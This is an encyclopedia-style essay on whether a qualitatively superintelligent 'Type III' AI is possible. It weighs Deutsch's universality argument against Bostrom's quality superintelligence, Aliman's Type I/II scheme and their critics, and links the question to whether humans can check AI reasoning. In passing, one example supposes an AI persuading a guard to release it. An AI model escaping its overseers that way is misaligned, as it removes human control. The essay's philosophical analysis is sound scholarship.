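# Type III AI: Whether a Qualitatively Superintelligent System Is Possible and Whether AI Safety Should Plan for It

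## What "Type III" means and how it differs from other kinds of superintelligence

A Type III AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would think faster than humans and also be smarter in kind, able to have thoughts that humans could not reach with any amount of extra time or memory. Computers are already faster than people at many tasks, and few participants in this debate doubt that a machine could one day do whatever a human mind does at many times the speed. Whether a machine could also be smarter in kind is an open question in philosophy and AI research.

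Whether a Type III AI is possible matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, because some safety plans depend on people checking an AI's reasoning. Those plans fail if the AI can think things that people cannot follow. Those who reject the idea of a Type III AI mostly draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a mind able to understand explanations can in principle understand any explanation, so other minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory. They add that nobody has explained how a Type III AI could exist. Their opponents think it unlikely that human brains happen to be at the upper limit of intelligence. The two sides often use the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

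### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Accounts of AI progress usually rank systems by level of capability. In the common version, given in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), artificial narrow intelligence performs a single function at human level or better, artificial general intelligence can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can, and artificial superintelligence ranks above both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later debate, defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition specifies the results but not how a system would achieve them, and Bostrom went on to distinguish three forms of superintelligence.

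*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His example is a human brain simulated in software on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, such a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, work that a person could also do given enough time.

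A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present cognitive system across many very general domains. An example would be a scientific community thousands of times larger than today's and much better at dividing up its work. Today's scientific community does not qualify, even though it outperforms a lone scientist, because Bostrom's definition requires far outperforming every existing system, including groups.

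Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". In his comparison, it would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass chimpanzees. More time would not enable a chimpanzee to do algebra, and neither would working with a thousand others. The comparison illustrates the idea but cannot show that such a mind is possible. A follower of Deutsch would answer that humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, and that there is no comparable step beyond that ability.

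Bostrom's quality superintelligence needs to be only as fast as a human. *Building Safer AGI* proposes making AI safer by restricting its memory, processing and clock speed, but concedes that an AI held to human speed by its hardware could still be qualitatively superintelligent. Such an AI would meet Bostrom's definition without being a Type III AI, which has to be both faster than humans and qualitatively smarter. The difference is probably small in practice, since whoever built the slow machine could try running it on faster chips. It is still worth distinguishing speed from quality, because Deutsch's followers readily grant that an AI could be faster than humans. Evidence of speed alone therefore does not help settle whether a Type III AI is possible.

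Breadth of ability is also separate from a difference in kind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports a distinction by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who divides "hyperintelligent" AI into "savant" systems and superintelligence, which exceeds humans in virtually all domains. The paper also warns that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assumptions about broad ability, and that odd errors do not by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. A system might be far ahead of every human in mathematics and clumsy elsewhere, and we would still have to ask whether its lead was one of kind.

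### Type I and Type II systems

The numbering in "Type III" continues a scheme that the AI safety researcher Nadisha-Marie Aliman and several co-authors proposed in 2020. Their scheme sorts systems by a particular mental ability, regardless of performance, and has little to do with Bostrom's.

*Error-Correction for AI Safety*, a conference paper on artificial general intelligence by Aliman, Elands and colleagues, gave the first version of the Type I and Type II definitions. It defined a Type II system as one that can form counterfactual hypotheses, or ideas about what could happen, what could have happened, and why. Such a system can simulate "what I could do" and "what I could have done", and it can come up with "what if" questions. All other systems are Type I. By this definition, humans are Type II and present-day AI systems are Type I.

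Later that year, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) changed the test for a Type II system to whether it can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge, meaning knowledge of how and why something happens rather than just a rule that predicts it. A tide table predicts high water at one harbour, but someone who understands that the Moon's gravity raises the tides can also work out what would happen on a planet with two moons. This emphasis comes from Deutsch, who regards the creation of new explanations as the one uniquely significant thing about humans.

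The two definitions overlap a good deal, because a person who knows why something happened can usually say what would have happened otherwise. They differ on consciousness. The first paper's working definition lists abilities, and the paper adds an assumption that anything with those abilities would not be a "philosophical zombie", a being that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience. The second paper includes consciousness in the definition itself, which makes Type II status hard to check from outside. An AI could produce many proofs, each with a clear commentary, and a critic could still classify it as Type I on the ground that it was not conscious.

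Consciousness alone does not make a system Type II either. In *Immoral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) extend the scheme from systems to all entities. Their examples of Type I include dogs, which they regard as conscious, as well as thoughts, dreams, mechanical tools, decision trees and chatbots. Humans are the only Type II entities they know of, but they think an artificial one is possible. In the companion chapter *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) argue that no law of nature forbids a Type II AI and that computation is universal, meaning that one computer can, with enough time and memory, run any program that another can.

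Intelligence does not determine a system's type, and this is the scheme's most useful feature for the present question. In the first 2020 paper, Aliman and colleagues state that a superintelligent system is not necessarily Type II, and that Type II systems are not necessarily more intelligent than Type I systems. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of a scenario in which superintelligent systems are used worldwide after their designers mistakenly gave them the wrong objectives, and Aliman and colleagues class those systems as Type I. So a machine could surpass humans in scale and speed, and even cause a catastrophe, without understanding anything in Aliman and colleagues' sense of the word. Type II status does not make a system more dangerous either, and Aliman and Kester liken comparing the dangers of the two types to comparing those of humans and knives.

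Bostrom's three forms and the Type I/Type II split therefore classify AI by different criteria, and the second 2020 paper presents them as the vocabularies of two rival approaches to safety. Proponents of "artificial stupidity" would hold AI abilities at or below human level, and they worry about all three of Bostrom's forms. In the "eternal creativity" approach, all that matters is whether a system can create and understand explanations. In a footnote, Aliman and colleagues report that under eternal creativity, superintelligence does not imply "profound *qualitative* differences" from humans, and they cite Deutsch for the view that only speed and memory would separate the two. This is the position of one approach and not clearly the settled opinion of all three authors, since Yampolskiy has also written in favour of artificial stupidity. The earlier paper had also allowed that Type II AIs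 "could exceed humans in speed of thinking and intelligence", without explaining what greater intelligence would consist of apart from speed.

### A third number

Both 2020 papers name only two types, and Aliman's 2021 book *Cyborgnetics* has the same two in its subtitle, *The Type I vs. Type II Split*. "Type III" continues the numbering and refers to a mind that is both faster than ours and qualitatively smarter.

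The original scheme's definitions leave no room for Type III, because Type I contains everything that isn't Type II. An AI that consciously created and understood explanations beyond human reach would be Type II, as humans are, because that type covers any system that consciously creates and understands explanations. An AI that produced superhuman results without understanding would be Type I, like chatbots and dogs. Putting either AI in a third type implies that it differs from humans as fundamentally as humans differ from chatbots. People who reject Type III AI reject that claim, but they can still accept that some minds would be far above ours on the same scale.

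In her later work *Acentric Intelligence*, Aliman distinguishes "quantity" from "quality" superintelligence and calls an artificial quality superintelligence impossible. Yet she does not treat human intelligence as an absolute baseline, and she allows that civilisations with higher levels of intelligence than ours could exist. On her account, a quantity superintelligence would reach new, paradigm-changing explanations sooner than humans do.

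She also defends a much stronger thesis, that no civilisation can reliably build anything superintelligent relative to itself. This is separate from the denial of Type III AI. Someone could agree with Deutsch that all explaining minds are of one kind and still expect engineers to build much faster ones. *Acentric Intelligence* presents the stronger thesis as a postulate that a successful machine could help to refute, so the thesis is not by itself evidence against such a machine.

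### What "qualitatively smarter" could mean

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) summarizes Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence briefly. A speed superintelligence is like a faster human, a collective superintelligence is like a group of humans, and a quality superintelligence does what humans can't. The summary is handy, but the last definition depends on what "can't" means. No human can multiply ten thousand pairs of long numbers in a morning, but people don't consider a spreadsheet qualitatively smarter than a human because it can.

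Writers might mean at least three things when they call a system qualitatively smarter than humans. These meanings have no settled names, so this report uses descriptive ones. On the *discovery reading*, the system finds results that humans could never find, even with unlimited time, helpers and tools. On the *comprehension reading*, it holds explanations that humans could not understand even if someone taught them. On the *practical reading*, humans could catch up with it given unlimited time, but not in the time they have.

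The discovery, comprehension and practical readings can give different answers about the same AI. Suppose an AI takes a week to find a mathematical proof that humans would need a thousand years to find and a month to learn. On the discovery reading, this doesn't show that the AI is qualitatively smarter, because humans would eventually have found the proof. Nor does it on the comprehension reading, because a good student could learn the proof in a month. On the practical reading it does, because no one alive can wait a thousand years, and any decision that depends on the theorem will come long before then.

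Speed alone could produce the result that the practical reading describes. A thousand years is about 52,000 weeks, so a simulated copy of the world's mathematicians, running 52,000 times faster than life, would also deliver the proof in a week without being any smarter than the original. We can tell the cases apart by imagining the AI slowed to a human pace of thought. If it then needs a thousand years, its advantage was speed, but if it still needs only a week, it gets far more out of each step of thinking than people do, which can reasonably be called a difference in quality. A Type III AI on the practical reading would have both advantages. The test would be less clear-cut in a laboratory, because a machine that does not think in human-sized steps has no obvious human pace to slow down to.

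The discovery reading is more demanding than it looks. Anyone with a computer and unlimited time can search for proofs blindly, by listing every possible string of symbols in order of length and having a program check whether each one is a valid proof. If a statement has a proof, this search eventually finds it. The search is wildly impractical, since an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10<sup>20,000</sup> strings of 10,000 characters, while the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But because the discovery reading allows "any amount of time", no provable theorem is beyond human discovery.

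Much the same is true of explanations outside mathematics, provided that people can tell a right one from a wrong one, because they could list every possible text and test each in turn. So if humans could never find a result, they probably could not recognise it when shown it either, and the discovery reading then leads to the comprehension reading. A defender of the discovery reading can fairly object that blind search should not count because it involves no insight, but must then say which tools humans may use and for how long. Every such limit moves the claim closer to the practical reading.

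Discovering a result, however, does not guarantee understanding it. Humans using the blind search might find a valid proof so long and shapeless that no person could ever say why the theorem holds. To satisfy the comprehension reading, the AI must have an explanation that makes sense to it but that no teaching could get across to humans, so a verified proof that nobody understands is not enough.

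The example of a single proof leaves out an in-between case. Suppose the AI produces a new proof every day, and each takes a person a month to learn. One mathematician could learn twelve of the 365 proofs produced each year. It would take about thirty people working full time to learn them all, and each would know only a small part of the whole, even though any single proof is within human understanding. This case also fits the practical reading, which covers people falling behind in learning results as well as in finding them.

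Whether a Type III AI is possible depends on which of these readings a writer has in mind, and the best-known texts are not always clear about this. Bostrom ranks quality superintelligence as in some sense the most capable of his three forms, because it could solve problems that are for practical purposes outside the direct reach of the other two. The qualification about practical purposes suggests the practical reading. His comparison with animals suggests the comprehension reading, since no amount of teaching would enable a chimpanzee to follow algebra. Deutsch's view that minds differ only in speed and memory, and that technology can even these out, conflicts with the discovery and comprehension readings but not with a thousand-year lead that lasts until the technology arrives. A writer who affirms the practical reading and one who denies the comprehension reading can therefore both be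 right, even while they argue about whether "qualitative superintelligence" is possible.

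## The argument that minds beyond ours can differ only in speed and memory

Deutsch's case against Type III AI starts from the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, an old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, and Deutsch thinks a human brain can likewise run any program that any other possible mind can.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives a very short version of the argument. He is answering the worry that AIs might become so good at thinking that humans would be like insects to them. He replies that human brains can think anything such an AI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalize both. This version leaves out a premise about explanation, which he defends in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. With that premise included, the argument has five steps:

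1. Brains are physical objects, and a universal computer can compute whatever a physical object does. Thinking is therefore a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, and human brains are universal computers.
3. Humans are universal explainers, so they can in principle understand anything that can be explained.
4. Another mind can therefore exceed humans only in speed and memory.
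5. Technology can equalize speed and memory.

### How the steps work

The first step draws on Deutsch's work in physics. He sets it out in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Deutsch holds that a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, can perform any computation that any physical object can perform. A brain is a physical object, so some program must exist that does what a brain does.

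He also treats the universal Turing machine as an upper limit. No AI can compute more than such a machine can, so in his view an AI could at most be an artificial general intelligence, and humans are already general intelligences. The limit is real, but systems within it can still differ in what they can do. For example, a tax program can't play chess, even on a laptop that can also run a chess program.

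The second step depends on emulation, in which one computer imitates another by breaking the other's work into elementary operations. A machine with no multiply instruction can find 7 × 8 by adding 7 eight times, which takes longer but gives the same answer.

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answers the objection that another mind could have special hardware that we lack. He uses the example of a person born without whatever part of the brain produces love. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could let the person feel love. A device could likewise give us any special kind of insight that aliens or AIs got from a hypothetical extra brain part.

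The third step concerns software, the ideas and ways of thinking that a brain runs. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch defends this step against the biologist Richard Dawkins and the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Dawkins argued that our senses evolved to detect what mattered to our ancestors, so we can see ripe fruit but not neutrinos, and that we have no reason to expect more of our brains. Rees suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

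Deutsch replies to Rees that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no computer could supply, Deutsch argues, then Rees is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable, which is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

### The jump to universality

Deutsch thinks it is no coincidence that evolution stopped at the highest possible kind of mind, although it may look like a striking one, because many systems have made what he calls a jump to universality. In such a jump, someone makes a small change to solve a local problem, and the system turns out to cover every case in its domain.

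Deutsch's clearest example is numerals. The Romans had no symbol above M, for a thousand, so they had to write nine thousand as nine Ms, which is little better than tally marks. Adding a symbol for a larger number would only have postponed the problem. The modern system can represent any whole number with just ten digits, because a digit's position determines its value. Deutsch finds the same pattern in alphabets, movable type and computers. Charles Babbage first designed a machine to print mathematical tables, and later realised that a version able to punch and select its own instruction cards could compute anything that a human clerk could.

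Once a numeral system can represent every whole number, no other system can represent more of them. Another system could be better only by being more compact or quicker to use. Deutsch reasons the same way about explanation, so he allows no level above the universal explainer.

Deutsch also uses this idea to answer Dawkins, arguing that evolution did not have to select for an ability to do physics. He argues that early humans could copy a complex skill, such as making fire, only by guessing what the other person was trying to achieve with each action. Evolution favoured this ability to guess and correct explanations because it preserved useful customs, and the ability happened to extend far beyond them. Almost no progress followed for hundreds of thousands of years, which he attributes to cultures that suppressed new ideas.

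The history of numerals supports this argument less than it seems to. A system is universal only over some domain. Digits can express every whole number, but no finite string of them gives the square root of two exactly, and a scribe who dealt only in whole numbers would never have noticed the gap. We might likewise be universal over the kinds of explanation we know how to look for, and there might be other kinds.

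Deutsch is more cautious than some of his followers. *The Beginning of Infinity* allows that there could be several levels of universality in this area, and only tentatively assumes that there are not. It also describes quantum computers as having a higher level of universality than ordinary ones. An ordinary computer can emulate a quantum computer, but the resources required grow exponentially. Describing a general state of 300 quantum bits takes about 10<sup>90</sup> numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So two machines can differ only in speed and memory and still be so far apart that the weaker one could never match the stronger in practice. Deutsch would answer that the weaker machine's owners could build a quantum computer too, but that answer relies on step 5.

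### Two later versions of the argument

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, defends a stricter version. It combines Deutsch's ideas with critical rationalism, the philosopher Karl Popper's theory that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. The post concludes that humans can create any knowledge that can be created, and that any other being can either do the same or create none. It puts dogs in the second group because they merely adjust programs that evolution gave them. It therefore holds that AI will arrive in a single jump and that no AI can exceed the human level, even by improving itself.

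The post gives two arguments against partial knowledge creators. One is that guessing and criticising work on any problem, so a mind that could use them on only some problems would be harder to build than one without that limit. The other is that universality adds little cost, which is why manufacturers put general-purpose chips in washing machines. But many simpler devices, such as pocket calculators, can compute only some things. And although nothing can be partly universal, just as no number can be partly infinite, that doesn't mean a system must be universal to create any knowledge. A commenter on the post pointed to Adam, a robot scientist that formed hypotheses about yeast, then designed and ran experiments to test them.

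The post also goes further than Deutsch on speed. It argues that faster hardware would not directly make an AI create knowledge faster, since people don't use their brains fully and bad ideas hold them back. That may be true of some people some of the time, but it is hard to believe of an AI that could try a thousand ideas while a person tried one, unless nearly all of its ideas were useless.

The post dates from the time of AlphaGo, so it uses that Go-playing program as its example of a system that creates nothing. It argues that if AlphaGo could learn to ride a bicycle or post to LessWrong, it would already be universal. Language models now write forum posts on almost any subject. Anyone who keeps to that test must either call them universal or credit their output to the people who wrote their training data, much as the post credits AlphaGo's skill to its programmers. *Why I no longer find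 rationalist AI safety arguments* keeps the idea of a jump to universality but denies that language models have made it. It argues that larger models are better at recognizing patterns but do not become universal explainers, and that an AI that was one would be a person.

A second version of the argument does not rely on universal computers. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes replacing the word "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". It defines intelligence as the ability to cope with constraints, such as missing information or conflicting demands, and claims there are exactly eight ways to do this. On this view, better equipment would let a mind use the eight ways faster and more widely, but could not add a ninth. The essay compares this to a dragster being much faster than a bicycle, though both are wheeled transport.

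Even if the list of eight is complete, its categories are too broad to show much about what a mind can do within them. A beginner who knows how all six kinds of chess piece move will still lose to a grandmaster. The essay also considers the objection that a large enough change in quantity can become a change in quality, as when water turns to steam. Its answer is that steam shows new behaviour but obeys the same physics. People who think a Type III AI is possible could accept this, because the new behaviour they expect doesn't require new physics.

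The essay's other argument is that a mathematical proof only its author could ever follow would be a failure to communicate, not a superior proof. But nobody can communicate algebra to a chimpanzee, and we don't conclude that algebra is meaningless. The argument works only if humans can understand everything worth understanding, which is the point in dispute.

### From computing anything to explaining anything

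The steps about hardware cannot establish the conclusion by themselves, because they apply to other animals too. *The Critical Rationalist View* treats a dog's brain as a universal computer that someone could in principle reprogram to be a person. In the interview with Patel, Deutsch guesses that the same is true of apes. He says giving an ape a human mind would take intricate changes to its neurons, but he expects its smaller memory would be enough.

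So if universal hardware put two minds on the same level, chimpanzees would be on our level. Deutsch himself attributes the difference between us and chimpanzees to the program that the brain runs. Someone who expects an AI to surpass us as we surpass chimpanzees can therefore accept everything he says about hardware. A better program might still separate an AI from us, and only step 3 of the argument rules this out.

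J. S. Hall, writing about self-improving AI, distinguishes computational universality, the ability of any computer to run any program, from a hypothetical learning universality, the level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Even if humans can eventually build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build its own equal, it does not follow that either can improve without limit. Hall therefore leaves open the possibility that human intelligence is not quite universal in the second sense.

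Deutsch's reply to Rees does not show that if humans could never explain something, nobody could. The world would be inexplicable only if it contained things nobody could ever explain. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural. The usual answer, that chimpanzees can't explain anything and we can, assumes that the ability to explain has no degrees, so that any being with some of it has all of it.

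Patel challenges this assumption with the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door. The cat seems to have guessed how the handle works and tested the guess. If that counts as a limited form of creativity, human creativity might also be limited, just less so. Deutsch answers that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for acting in places it has never seen. A wolf running through a new forest uses such a program too, but neither animal can tell a story, which he sees as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

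Patel also raises differences between people. He cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle with tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could, apart from those with serious brain defects. He compares the rest to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel objects that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which points to differences in the brain. Deutsch suggests that some unmeasured factor, perhaps how adults treat children who look a certain way, could produce the same correlation.

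These exchanges matter because humans are the only universal explainers proposed so far, and so the only test case. Deutsch's position is consistent, but it is hard to see what could count against it. If a student never grasps a subject, Deutsch can always say that the student lacked some earlier idea or did not want to learn it enough. The mathematics of universal computers does not prove step 3, so it is best regarded as a bold conjecture, which is how Deutsch and Popper describe good theories in general.

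### Running a program and understanding it

Even if we could understand an AI's thoughts by running its program ourselves, doing so could take far longer than a human lifetime. Suppose that an AI takes 10<sup>15</sup> elementary steps to find and understand a new theory. Present-day AI chips can do about that many arithmetic operations in a second. A person doing one step per second with pencil and paper, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years, roughly a hundred times as long as our species has existed. If they wrote one character per step, at 3,000 characters to a page, their notes would fill more than 300 billion pages.

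Time is a smaller problem than understanding. If the steps could be divided evenly among eight billion people, each person would have 125,000 of them, and the work would take about a day and a half. Humanity would then have carried out every step of the AI's thinking, but quite possibly nobody would know what the theory was about. A single person who lived long enough to do every step might not know either. They would have followed instructions such as "if the symbol is 1, write 0 and move left", and nothing guarantees that doing so would lead them to understand the theory.

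The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the person, the rulebook and the notes together understand Chinese. If that reply is correct, the difficulty for Deutsch's argument is even clearer, because the whole arrangement would understand the AI's theory while the person moving the pencil still would not.

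Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding. In the conversation with Walker, he points out that a universal machine starts with almost no knowledge. Someone has to create that knowledge before the machine is useful, and he regards this as the hard part. A human who wanted to understand the AI's theory would therefore have to learn it, by guessing at what it means and correcting the guesses. This is a more sensible account than one in which the human works through the AI's computation with a pencil for 32 million years. But it means that emulation does little to support the argument, because it leaves open whether humans can learn every explanation, which step 3 was supposed to settle.

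### Finite lives and the augmentation reply

Deutsch accepts that there are things people cannot do. He tells Patel that death limits the number of conversations a person can have, and that we could not solve some travelling salesman problems within the age of the universe. The task in these problems is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With thirty cities there are about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe to check them all.

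Yet a laptop can quickly find the best route through thirty cities, because mathematicians have found methods that avoid checking most of the routes. A better method can help more than any realistic increase in speed, so minds can differ importantly in their methods, not only in speed and memory. Deutsch would classify the method as knowledge, which anyone can learn. That is fair for methods people have already discovered. But an AI that kept finding better ones before we did would still have a lead over us that faster chips alone would not close.

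*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch makes a category mistake by confusing what a system could do in theory with how well it performs. All universal computers can run the same computations in theory, but a data centre far outperforms a pocket computer. Real minds have limited memory, attention and speed, and the critique suggests that some explanations may be accessible only to a superintelligent AI or to aliens. Its companion piece, *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025), places minds on a continuum from chess engines to an ideal universal explainer. It puts humans far along this continuum but not at the end, and argues that if general intelligence required literal universality, humans would not have it either.

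The accusation is partly unfair, because Deutsch makes an explicit exception for speed and memory. He also grants that no real computer is perfectly universal. He tells Walker that his own computer has finite memory and will one day break down, but that for the purpose at hand it behaves just as a universal Turing machine would. But this defence holds only for tasks that stay within those limits. It works for a video call, but it might not work for an explanation with a million parts that make sense only together. Notes would help a reader store the parts, but the reader would still have to see how they fit together while holding only a few in working memory at once.

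Deutsch replies that humans can be augmented, which is step 5 of his argument. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to make our own thinking just as fast. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that this changes the subject, since a radically augmented human would have a different kind of intelligence. But Deutsch defines people by their ability to create explanations, so in his view changing our genes or adding memory would no more make us a different kind of being than wearing clothes or using a telescope does.

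Whether an augmented human is still human is partly a matter of definition. The more important weakness of step 5 is that it doesn't say when such augmentation will be possible. Physics doesn't seem to rule out a faster brain, but nobody can yet speed up a person's thinking the way engineers can move an AI program to a faster chip. A computer only partly makes up for this, because its user still reads and thinks at human speed. Even if augmented humans might eventually understand everything an AI does, that is no reason to rely on people to check its work today.

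### What the argument excludes

If all five steps hold, no AI could be qualitatively smarter than humans in the discovery sense, because humans could eventually reach any result that an AI could. This is the easiest part to accept, since blind search would eventually find a proof of every provable theorem.

The argument would also exclude the comprehension reading, but only if step 3 is true, and with one qualification. Deutsch allows that some explanations might require more speed or memory than an unaided human has. If people could follow such an explanation only after augmentation, no amount of teaching would enable present-day humans to understand it. An AI that understood it would be qualitatively smarter than present-day humans on the comprehension reading, even if Deutsch is right about what humans could become.

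The practical reading still holds in full, and people otherwise sceptical of AI accept something close to it. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins denies that AI can make genuine discoveries in open-ended science. But he grants that in closed domains, such as games with fixed rules, computers can make discoveries that humans lack the endurance, speed or calculating power to make.

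How far ahead of us an AI could get depends on the subject. Pinker points out in the conversation with Walker that a fast-thinking AI would still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial, and Deutsch agrees that the need for experiments makes runaway self-improvement implausible. Mathematics doesn't have this delay, so a fast enough AI could get centuries ahead of us there, while its medical research would still be limited by how long trials take.

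## The argument that a Type III AI would be an unexplained entity

Someone who doubts that humans can understand everything explicable can still object to Type III AI on the ground that nobody has explained what one would be. The objection depends on Deutsch's view of which things science should take seriously. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Science should admit entities that figure in good explanations, and no others.
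2. A good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains.
3. Nobody has said what being "smarter in kind" consists of or how it would work.
4. A Type III AI is therefore not yet a scientific hypothesis.

This argument's conclusion holds only until someone supplies the missing explanation, whereas the universality argument would permanently rule out a difference in kind.

### What makes an explanation hard to vary

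In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch uses a Greek myth about the seasons as his example. The god Hades abducts Persephone and releases her on condition that she return to the underworld for part of each year. While she is away, her mother Demeter grieves and makes the earth cold and barren. A storyteller could change almost any detail, such as having Persephone go back each year out of love or for revenge, and the myth would still account for winter.

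Astronomers explain the seasons by the tilt of Earth's axis, which is about 23 degrees and gives each hemisphere more direct sunlight for half the year. This explanation is harder to change than the myth of Demeter, because a smaller tilt would make the seasons milder and no tilt would almost eliminate them. The tilt also implies that Australia has summer during Europe's winter. A Greek who learned of this could have kept the myth by adding that Demeter sends her warmth south, but an astronomer who found winter everywhere at once would have had to give up the theory.

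Aliman and colleagues adopt the same standard when, following Deutsch, they describe science as a quest for hard-to-vary explanations. Claims about Type III AI often fall short of it. Someone might say that such an AI could talk any guard into releasing it because it would be smarter in kind. They could add that it could forecast the weather a year ahead, or that it couldn't, without changing anything else in their account. We can explain a chess program's wins much better. It searches millions of positions and has learned which are promising, so we can predict that it will play worse if we cut its search short.

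A weakness of the first premise is that Deutsch's test is meant for things that somebody says exist. Astronomers came to believe in Neptune because it explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody claims that a Type III AI exists or explains anything we have seen. The aeroplane didn't figure in any explanation in 1800 either, and people who concluded that nobody could build one were wrong. For a future machine, we need a good explanation of why it is possible. A defender can rewrite the first premise to require that, and the argument then depends mostly on the third premise.

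Some writers have tried to say what the difference would consist of. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy, who co-wrote both of the 2020 papers with Aliman, compares it to the gap between classes of abstract machines. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether the brackets match in every formula, because some formulas have more levels of nesting than it can track. With a memory that it can keep adding to, it can check them all. The second machine can do something that the first can't, and we know why. But Yampolskiy concedes that people would belong to the same class as a superintelligence if they had infinite time, and would fall short of it only in practice.

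*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) makes the simpler proposal of measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge. By that measure, an AI could be a thousand times more intelligent than we are without being different in kind. Both proposals make the practical reading, on which humans could catch up but not in the time they have, somewhat more specific. Neither describes an explanation that people could not understand even if taught, so the third premise still holds for the comprehension reading.

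### The possible-or-forbidden rule

Another of Deutsch's principles seems to help the other side. He holds that every physical transformation is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Suppose some transformation broke no law, yet nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew. This failure would itself be a regularity in nature, and a regularity of that sort is what we mean by a law, so a law would forbid the transformation after all.

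Deutsch later proposed a framework for physics, constructor theory, based on this idea. Physicists usually predict what will happen from a starting state and laws of motion. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) explains that constructor theory would instead express every law as a statement about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. *Constructed emotions and superinformation* (2020) defines a task as a transformation specified by its inputs and outputs, and a constructor as anything that can carry out a task and remain able to do it again. Examples of constructors include catalysts and programs that run automated factories.

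In their 2020 conference paper, Aliman and colleagues apply the rule to AI. They say that no physical law rules out a Type II AI, one that can consciously create and understand explanations, and conclude, without knowing how to build one, that it "must be possible". The same passage quotes Deutsch's 2012 complaint that research on artificial general intelligence had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thought the field needed a breakthrough in philosophy, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel blamed slow hardware, a lack of funding and the difficulty of getting many components to work together. If not knowing how to build a system were enough to exclude it from science, Type II AI would be excluded too.

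No known law forbids a Type III AI, but that doesn't show that one is possible, and the same is true of the other type. The rule guarantees that one of the two alternatives is true, but there may be a law we don't know about. In 1800 no known law forbade travelling faster than light, and physicists discovered that limit a century later.

The existence of humans is better evidence that Type II AI is possible than the absence of a known law against it. Humans are physical objects that create explanations, so no law of physics can forbid that. If a computer can do whatever a brain does, as Deutsch assumes, then an artificial system could create explanations too. No known mind provides similar evidence that Type III AI is possible.

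The other difficulty is that the rule applies only to a specified task, and "be smarter in kind" has no inputs or outputs. On the practical reading, the inputs might be mathematical problems that would each take humanity a thousand years, and the output a correct proof of each within a week. The task has to cover a range of problems, because a printer with one stored proof could handle a single problem. It can't cover every provable statement, because some proofs are too long to print in a week. But nobody knows of a law that prevents a machine from handling a narrower range, so a Type III AI of this sort is in much the same position as any other very ambitious technology.

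A task for the comprehension reading is harder to write down, because the output would have to be an explanation that no human could understand, however well someone taught it. If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything explicable, no such explanation exists and no machine could do the task, but it may be possible if he is wrong. So we would have to settle the dispute about universal explainers before we could use the rule.

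### Aliman's claim that explaining is not algorithmic

In a series of short papers from 2024, Aliman went much further than saying that Type III AI lacks an explanation. She argues in *Acentric Intelligence* that creating a paradigm-changing explanation is not algorithmic, meaning that no step-by-step procedure can reliably produce the new theory that replaces the old one. She accepts that algorithms can repeat existing knowledge faster and more reliably than people. She also accepts that they can quickly draw out its hidden consequences or generate ideas that contradict it, though with some loss of reliability.

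So her claim is only that an *algorithmic* quality superintelligence is impossible. She leaves open the possibility that a civilisation far more advanced than ours could one day build a non-algorithmic general intelligence from scratch.

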